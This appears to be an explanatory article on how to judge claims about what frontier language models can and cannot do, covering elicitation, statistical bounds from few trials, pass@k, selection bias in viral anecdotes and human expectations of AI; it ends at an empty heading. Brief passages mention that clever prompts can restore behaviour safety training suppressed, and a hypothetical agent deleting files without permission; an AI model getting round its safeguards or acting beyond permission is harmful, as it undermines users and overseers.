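# Checking anecdotal claims about what frontier AI models can and cannot do

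## What does it mean to say that a model can or cannot do something?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot, or reliably does perform some task. Companies make these claims when they announce products, researchers make them in papers, and regulators increasingly ask for them before a system's release. Most are now about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. The most consequential claims are about frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. Developers sometimes don't release their strongest models, and the term "public frontier" excludes those.

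In everyday use, people usually say "AI can do X" or "AI can't do X", which leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check the claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with one plain request per question and no web search. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a news story shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and the claim reaches doctors and regulators in that form. Without anyone being dishonest, a finding about one model in one setup has become a class-level claim, which is a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests of particular models.

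### The parts of a capability claim

"ChatGPT" is a product, and OpenAI changes the model behind it from time to time. A *snapshot* is one exact, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A model's *tier* is its place in its maker's range, from small and cheap or free to the largest and most expensive. GPT-4o mini was a tier below GPT-4o, so a poor result for GPT-4o mini doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done.

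The *configuration* is everything the tester sets around the model. It includes the prompt (the text the model receives) and any tools, such as web search or a way to run code. Many recent models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. A *harness*, or scaffold, is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, so it can, for example, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Sampling settings control how random the output is, and a budget caps the time, computation or money a run may use. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one go may get the answer right if it can run code.

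Whether that second result belongs to "the model" depends on what the term refers to. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that it can mean the bare trained network, the network with its hidden instructions and safety filters, or a whole product with search and fact-checking attached. They compare the filtered version to a fragile glass in a protective box. The box doesn't make the glass any less fragile, but a test of the boxed glass measures something other than the fragility of the glass itself.

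The ability being claimed may be something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstraction such as "reasoning". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, makes this distinction and gives the example of going from the claim that a model "solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems" to the claim that it "has expert-level mathematical reasoning". The broader claim may well be true of a given model, but olympiad scores alone do not establish it.

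Someone also has to decide what counts as success. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding between two updates. The newer version had only formatted its code differently, and the scoring rule did not account for the change.

A *trial* is one independent run of a model on a task. Outputs vary from run to run, so one wrong answer may be bad luck. It may also come from an ambiguous question or a bug in the software that reads the answers, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. The date of a test also matters because developers release new models every few weeks or months. A 2024 test cited in 2026 describes a product most readers no longer use.

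Finally, "human-level" means little without a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task under the same conditions. Critics often skip that measurement and judge machines against an idealised picture of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

With all of these details filled in, the claim about diagnosis might read as follows (the figures are invented): "In March 2026, the July 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o mini was given 100 written cases, one trial each, with one plain prompt, no reasoning mode and no tools. It named the right diagnosis in 52 cases. Family doctors who read the same cases named it in 61." This is detailed enough for another team to repeat the test.

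### Once, by default, reliably, or if well elicited

Even a complete description leaves the word "can" ambiguous. It may mean that the model did the thing once, does it by default, does it reliably, or could do it under the right conditions. People often switch between these meanings, but each needs different evidence.

A full record of the run and a checked result are enough to show that a model did something once, but that alone establishes little about what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a language model has ever given, yet almost no interesting claim about ability is true of it. How much one success proves depends on how likely it was to happen by luck.

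A claim about default behaviour needs a sample of ordinary requests, made under the settings that ordinary users have. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) shows that default behaviour can differ greatly from what a model is able to produce. It collected 300 outputs from three models across ten scenarios, looked for solutions that relied on something other than normal causes, such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence, and found none. When asked for such solutions outright, GPT-5.2 Instant supplied them in 25 of 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. This second test was exploratory, and such solutions are easy to write on request, but someone who read only the 300 outputs could have wrongly concluded that the models were unable to produce them.

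A model is reliable if it succeeds often enough, over many trials and a stated range of tasks, to meet a stated threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given problem. Below ε, which is very close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above a higher value, δ, the model solves the problem reliably. Problems between the two are ones the model sometimes gets right, including by lucky guess. The right value of δ depends on the use. A 90% success rate might be fine for first drafts of emails but dangerously low for drug doses, and if the task is harmful, even rare success may be too much.

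The last meaning involves *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance in a given test and its performance when well elicited. Reliable success in one good configuration shows that the model can do the task, while repeated failures show only that these testers did not succeed with these methods. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose replacing the flat "cannot" with a statistically testable claim that the success rate is below a stated threshold.

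A screenshot of a silly mistake is good evidence that a model failed once, but weak evidence that it could not have succeeded with a better prompt. Similarly, a polished demonstration video records one success, possibly the best of many attempts, but viewers tend to take it for reliable performance.

### Performance and competence

Talking about what a model "could" do assumes that it may have abilities a test doesn't reveal. Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is its underlying knowledge or capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

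Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Separating performance from competence can also confirm a difference between species. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

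Firestone offers three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or fit the task to each. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image recognition. Some image-recognition programs confidently label a patch of patterned noise "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "striped noise". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained even when the comparison was fair. Nine image networks of that period performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither the input nor the answer options could explain the failure.

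A language model can fail at a task for reasons other than poor reasoning. Models became notorious, for example, for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that a model receives text in chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. It describes the failure as closer to a limit of perception than to one of reasoning. That seems right as a point about reasoning, but a user who needed the letters counted still got a wrong answer.

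Success needs the same scrutiny. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) stresses that high accuracy does not show competence if a shallow shortcut could have produced it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

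Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the problem into a formula. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, treats a score as true ability plus random error, and random error averages out. For an AI system, Jo and Wilson write the score on item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the ability in question, s(xᵢ) the effect of how the question is phrased, r(h) the effect of sampling settings, g(c) the effect of context such as hidden instructions, and εᵢ the random part. Only εᵢ shrinks with repetition. A thousand trials with one badly chosen prompt give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

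### When does a model have a capability?

Harding and Sharadin start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions (prompt, settings, harness). This view works well for misleading failures, because a different prompt may still work, but badly for misleading successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. Memorised test questions cause the same problem on a larger scale.

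Harding and Sharadin add the condition that the model must be "trying". Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across questions, an output succeeds at X if the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at doing X. Their test for trying looks only at behaviour, and the term implies no inner will. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as "23 + 34" becoming "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that is parroting 57 still answers 57 after the switch to 24, so its answer was never an attempt at addition. An evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates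 the success rate among the rest.

The definition has since entered the evaluation literature, for instance in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Under this definition, a model that declines to write malware has not tried, so its refusal doesn't count as a failure or show whether it could. Safety training, on this view, mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place, which fits the fact that clever prompts or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back. Saying that a model "cannot" do something means that *no* set of background conditions would work, which no finite amount of testing can establish.

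Harding and Sharadin consider a hard case for their own account, in which safety training is so perfect that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so on their account, the model would have an ability that nothing can bring out. Most people would rather say that the training had removed the ability. Accounts of human ability based on what would happen "if she tried" have faced the same objection since the 1960s. One repair requires that some route to the result be practically available, which for a language model would mean having a real probability of producing the relevant text. Philosophers disagree about whether this repair works.

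Voudouris and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of how a model's probability of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by finding the force at which it breaks. One can't say whether a model can add, for example, without specifying how many digits the numbers have. A single average over a mixed set of problems hides how success varies with difficulty. They compare such an average to dipping eight assorted indicators, including a piece of chocolate, into a cup of tea, seeing five react, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The proposal is attractive, but it needs a scale of difficulty, and they concede that nobody yet knows what makes a problem hard for a language model.

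### Why ability is uneven

A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so an exam can skip the addition. Machines can do a hard task but fail an easier one often enough that the same assumption is unsafe for them. Firestone noted in 2020 that systems which solved college-level mathematics could fail to add up a row of ones. This pattern is usually called "jagged", and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the phrase "jagged intelligence" goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked much the same.

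How difficult a task is for a model depends heavily on how familiar the material is from training. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same 80 programming problems in common and obscure languages. The best models of early 2026 solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In Befunge-98, the obscure language they handled best, the top score was 11.2%. The problems were the same, so their logic cannot explain the drop. Unfamiliarity may not fully explain it either, because obscure languages are also awkward to write in.

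A model can also learn a hard task without fully learning the easier one inside it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* tests this with a small network and an artificial puzzle. The easy task is to compute sums from a board of records, and the hard task is to predict the category of the next board, which depends on one of those sums and on a mode carried over from earlier boards. The network that learned the hard task acquired only a patchy ability to compute the sums, and the gaps accounted for some, but not all, of its prediction errors. It is an open question whether large language models acquire their gaps in the same way.

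Users cannot see these gaps. A model may answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, with equal confidence, and a high average score does not show where the model fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* addresses this problem by defining capability over "slices", groups of tasks that share the same structure and conditions. Under this definition, "good at mathematics" becomes many smaller claims, each of which needs its own trials, including trials on easy tasks that a test for humans would leave out.

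## What can one success or one failure prove?

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to its language model GPT-3, people were sharing its mistakes as proof of what it couldn't do. The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) objected on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means running the model and reading its output. Gwern had found from experimenting with GPT-3 that when it seemed to fail, some other prompt or settings nearly always worked, so "the failure was mine".

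If "can" means that some configuration works, one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, while one failure shows only that one configuration failed once. But it matters a great deal whether the success was genuine, and enough failures together do count as evidence that the model can't do the task.

### Successes that prove less than they seem to

A model may succeed because the answer was already in its training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI's extra power in mathematics once seemed to come from finding forgotten proofs. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it's a different ability from inventing a new one.

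The person prompting the model may also have contributed to a success. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the prompts behind several celebrated AI proofs remain unpublished, so human insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree. Gwern's own method has the same weakness, because someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the right answer appears usually knows that answer and may have let some of it slip into the wording. A sensible check is to try the prompt that finally worked on new questions.

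A single success can also be luck. A program that guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time and has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Guessing is much less of a worry on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

### How much can ten trials show?

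In October 2026, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, First Proof (2026), gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours to work without human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, while a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

Start with the zero. If a system's true success rate on problems like these is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance drops to 5% when

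*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so no successes in ten trials is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 26%. A system that could solve a quarter of such problems would draw a blank about one time in eighteen.

The same calculation for *n* trials gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 30 failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Likewise, after 300 successes and no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. With ten trials the shortcut gives 30%, which is a little too high, so the exact formula is better.

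For a single trial, the formula gives a bound of 95%. One failure is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds 95% of the time, and one success with a model that succeeds only 5% of the time. A single screenshot has the same limits as evidence, even if nobody chose it for its result.

A score somewhere in the middle needs a range with two ends. The *Wilson interval* covers the true success rates that fit reasonably well with the observed one. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

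[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model succeeds on seven of ten problems, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Its true rate could be 70%, but it could also be below half.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which is unreliable on small samples. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even after only ten trials. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested it on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent, both of which take a few lines of code.

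The best system in First Proof, a harness called ProofCouncil that runs on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. Its Wilson interval is about 60% to 98%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for Astra alone, so a lead of two problems is weak evidence that the harness is better. The gap between seven and zero is much harder to explain by luck. But all of these intervals rest on the assumption that the ten problems are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. First Proof used problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, so the intervals don't apply to problems that need 60.

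### When repeated failure becomes evidence

Repeated failures can count as evidence that a model can't do something, so Gwern's remark is too strong if taken literally. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a serious attempt to find a model's limits. Epoch ran GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in the 32 runs, but the gains shrank as runs were added. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

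Epoch then drew ten problems at random from those that neither GPT-5 nor any other model had solved, and ran GPT-5 on each one 100 more times. It never succeeded. By the rule of three, its success rate was probably below 3% on any one of these problems and, based on all 1,000 new runs, below 0.3% on average across the ten. The first 32 failures don't count towards these bounds, because Epoch chose the problems based on them. For most purposes, it's fair to say GPT-5 couldn't solve these problems in that setup.

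The setup can affect whether a model succeeds. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch's collection with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Repeated failures also can't show that a model's success rate is zero rather than very small, no matter how many there are. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. Epoch would still call that problem within reach, even though the model would solve it only about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

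A result about GPT-5 also doesn't show what its successors can do. According to a Chinese-language report by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's research-level set, Tier 4, in September 2026.

Two or three failures are much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, consists of 68 open conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must produce a proof that a computer can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. In further attempts, most with a larger budget, it also proved two conjectures that it had failed to prove the first time, each in one attempt out of three. It failed to settle another 56 in two to five attempts each. Two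 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 78%, and five with a rate of up to 45%, so it would be premature to call any particular one of the 56 beyond the model's ability.

The testers' effort matters as much as the number of attempts. Failures are stronger evidence that a model can't do a task when the testers have varied the prompt, supplied the obvious tools, allowed a generous budget and confirmed that the same setup works on slightly easier problems.

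### At least once, or every time?

Epoch's two figures for GPT-5, 29% and 46%, are both correct answers to the question of how much of FrontierMath it can solve. The larger one is an example of *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A company that runs it 50 times and publishes the best result will probably have something impressive to show, but a customer who runs it once will probably be disappointed.

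The probability that all *k* trials succeed is *p*ᵏ, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat as the measure of whether success is consistently reproducible. It falls quickly even for good models:

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 | All 10 succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
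| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost never | almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost always | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | almost always | almost always | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | almost always | almost always | 90% | 61% |

Whether a model's success rate per attempt matters more than its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts depends on whether someone can easily recognise a correct answer. If a computer can check a proof, one correct proof in 50 attempts is enough, and the 49 failures cost only money. An assistant that books flights has to get each booking right the first time, and with a 90% success rate it will probably make at least one mistake in ten bookings.

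The two measures can even lead to different conclusions about whether a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a small open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after additional training on business tasks such as banking support. The training raised its single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. When they gave both versions 20 attempts at each task, the difference almost disappeared. Most likely, the training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time.

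Estimating pass@*k* takes some care. Putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased answer, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates with simulations. The standard remedy, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, is to run *n* trials, count the *c* successes, and ask how often a random batch of *k* of those trials would include at least one success:

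pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in ten trials, the estimate for pass@5 is 50%, whereas the naive formula gives 41%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and sometimes they aren't. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* noted that at a "temperature" of zero, which removes the randomness from a model's output, GPT-3 would return the same wrong answer every time, even to a question it would nearly always answer correctly with other settings. A hundred such failures are no more evidence than one. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against the related mistake of counting the test cases that one program passes as separate attempts to write it.

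Repeated runs of the same questions also don't count as new questions. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a model that made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, for 400 results in all. Treating these results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of that kind was 7.3 points, because the simulation had sampled only 20 tasks.

An average can hide this distinction too. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST (2026) found that a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem, so a single wrong answer there is a better guide to the result of a second try than one in the logic test.

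### How selection changes the evidence

So far, the person counting the trials has seen all of them. Someone scrolling through social media sees only the results that other people chose to post, which changes what they can conclude from those results.

Suppose people send a model a billion queries a day, less than half of ChatGPT's daily total in mid-2025 (UNU, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). A careful model that fails once in 100,000 queries would produce 10,000 failures a day, and a careless one that fails once in 1,000 would produce a million. Either number is more than enough for a viral post.

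The *likelihood ratio* measures how far evidence should shift someone's opinion between two hypotheses. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose that one failure in every 1,000 gets posted and reaches a particular reader. About ten of the careful model's failures will then reach that reader each day, and the chance of seeing at least one is 99.995%. For the careless model, the chance is almost exactly 100%. The likelihood ratio between them is 1.00005, so a screenshot of a chatbot telling someone to walk to the car wash barely helps the reader decide which of the two models produced it.

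If the same reader instead asks an ordinary question of their own and the model gets it wrong, the ratio is 1/1,000 divided by 1/100,000, or 100. That is strong evidence that the model is the careless one, even though the wrong answer could be identical in both cases.

The argument depends on there being many failures to choose from. If only one failure in ten million reached the reader, they would see one from the careful model about every thousand days and one from the careless model about every ten. Seeing one on a given day would then have a likelihood ratio of about 95. A failure from a specialised system with a few hundred users is therefore much more informative than one from ChatGPT. The number of posts might also be informative if people were equally keen to post about both models, but readers can rarely check that.

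Posted successes work the same way. Suppose enthusiasts make 100,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems with a model. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, they'll have 100 successes to show. If it succeeds once in ten, they'll have 10,000. A reader who sees three of these successes can't tell which rate is the true one. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a published lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom describe the result as a numerator without a denominator. Tao had told Quanta Magazine that spring that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

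A single success or failure doesn't show how often a model succeeds. But even when people post only selected examples, a verified success can be more informative than a verified failure. It shows that the model has some ability to do the task, since otherwise there would be no success to select. A failure shows only that the model sometimes fails, which hardly anyone doubts. The first solution to a famous open problem can therefore teach people something new, while another silly mistake usually can't.

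People also share outputs selectively. The commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* observed that a model's fans pass on its best outputs and its critics are even keener to pass on its worst. A feed full of failures may therefore mostly reflect who the reader follows.

### When an anecdote carries weight

A single result is much stronger evidence if someone fixed the question before seeing any answers. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in advance, and Epoch reported what happened on every one. Epoch's later attempts, which cost over $220,000 compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solved conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists these attempts separately and keeps the official score at 3%. An announcement that mentioned only the five solutions would have been accurate, but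 it would not have shown readers how often the model fails.

An individual can do something similar by reporting every trial. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested a prompt meant to make GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions, and he published all the examples he had run with it. GPT-3 sometimes gave that reply to meaningful questions and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis picked the questions, so the failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use, and he left out the results of a smaller test with someone else's original wording. Still, readers could count both the successes and the failures, which they can't do from a screenshot.

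A single case can also refute some claims. If a company says that its agent never deletes files without permission, one complete and authentic log of the agent doing so disproves the claim. If it says that a model cannot write working malware, one verified working sample from the model does the same. Both refutations hold even if the cases were cherry-picked, because "never" and "cannot" allow no exceptions.

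Most safety claims are less absolute and require only that failures be rare enough, given how much harm each one does. One failure seldom settles such a claim, and a short run of successes doesn't either. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 times. A model right at that limit would fail 10,000 times a day if it handled a billion queries a day.

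## How do people turn a few examples into a belief about AI?

Most people judge a model by a few of its answers, to their own questions or someone else's, and guess from those how it would do on questions they haven't asked. Researchers have measured how people make these guesses and where the guesses go wrong.

### From one answer to the next question

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these guesses the "human generalization function". The function takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the probability a person gives to the model getting the second question right.

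An online survey measured how people change their expectations of a language model after seeing one example of its work. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a model would answer it correctly. They then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and estimated the chance for the first question again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

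For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected of it on the other. For example, people don't take a model's knowledge of a television sitcom as a sign that it is good at arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict which ones would shift beliefs, and showed participants more of those. On 492 pairs kept aside for testing, BERT scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small program could learn the pattern, so people generalise in a fairly consistent way.

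Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. BERT estimated the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. People's expectations about a hard chemistry question changed little after a correct answer to a basic question about colour, but were more likely to change after a wrong one.

This way of generalising can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who has seen it do multivariable calculus may also trust it with single-variable calculus, which is easier, and get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

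To test real models for this problem, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results:

score = *y* × *b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, *b* is the person's belief that it would, and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A person with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, that threshold is 50%, and if α is 99, it is 99%. The researchers averaged the score over 500 pairs of questions for each of eight models and divided by the maximum possible. Four of the eight show the pattern:

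| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. This is probably because a stronger model gets more of the first questions right, which leads people to expect correct answers to other questions, including those it will get wrong.

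The reversal in the table is small and depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Dividing by the maximum score also removes GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes, so the result doesn't show that people would be harmed more by using GPT-4 than Alpaca. The low scores in the last column are more striking than the order of the models. At that threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and the scores imply that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

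### Why the inference works for people

When a person fails an easy question, it is sensible to expect them to fail harder ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has equal numbers of strong and weak students. Strong students get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak students get 80% and 10%. Before seeing any work, the teacher should give a new student a 35% chance of getting a hard question right. If the student then fails an easy question, the odds are 20 to 1 that the student is weak, and the chance drops to about 12%. Failing a hard question instead would have lowered it only to about 25%, because strong students often fail those too.

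The calculation assumes that one underlying ability drives all the results and that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this the "Ability Model" and note that designers of standardised tests rely on similar assumptions. They argue that people apply the model to AI using how difficult the questions are for humans, which they call "human projection". This can lead to badly mistaken beliefs because AI models' abilities are so uneven.

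Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school exam. It got 82% right, and its results had essentially no relation to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easy ones and about a fifth of the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of how it had done. The average prediction was 80%, close to the actual score. But people expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

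Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success raised predictions more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Based on the regression results, a success on one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. In this experiment, then, success on a hard problem distorted beliefs more than failure on an easy one.

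Some people kept the habit even after practice. In another experiment, people made 60 choices between handing a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. Humans were better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI was far better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of people ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the same AI appeared as a plain "black box". The groups were small, with just under 60 people in each.

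Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea outside the laboratory, using a parenting-advice chatbot called Dewey. They showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes that Dewey had made, all equally useless as answers. Some were mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, comparable to answering that question with advice about baby food. After seeing the strange mistakes, 39% of people chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after seeing the understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and a strange mistake was no better evidence against it than an ordinary one. People's stronger reaction to strange mistakes may partly explain why absurd failures spread so well online.

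GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that newer models share its flat pattern of mistakes. If a current model's errors followed human difficulty more closely, the same inference would work better. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about people's habits than about how much those habits mislead them today.

### Beliefs that carry over

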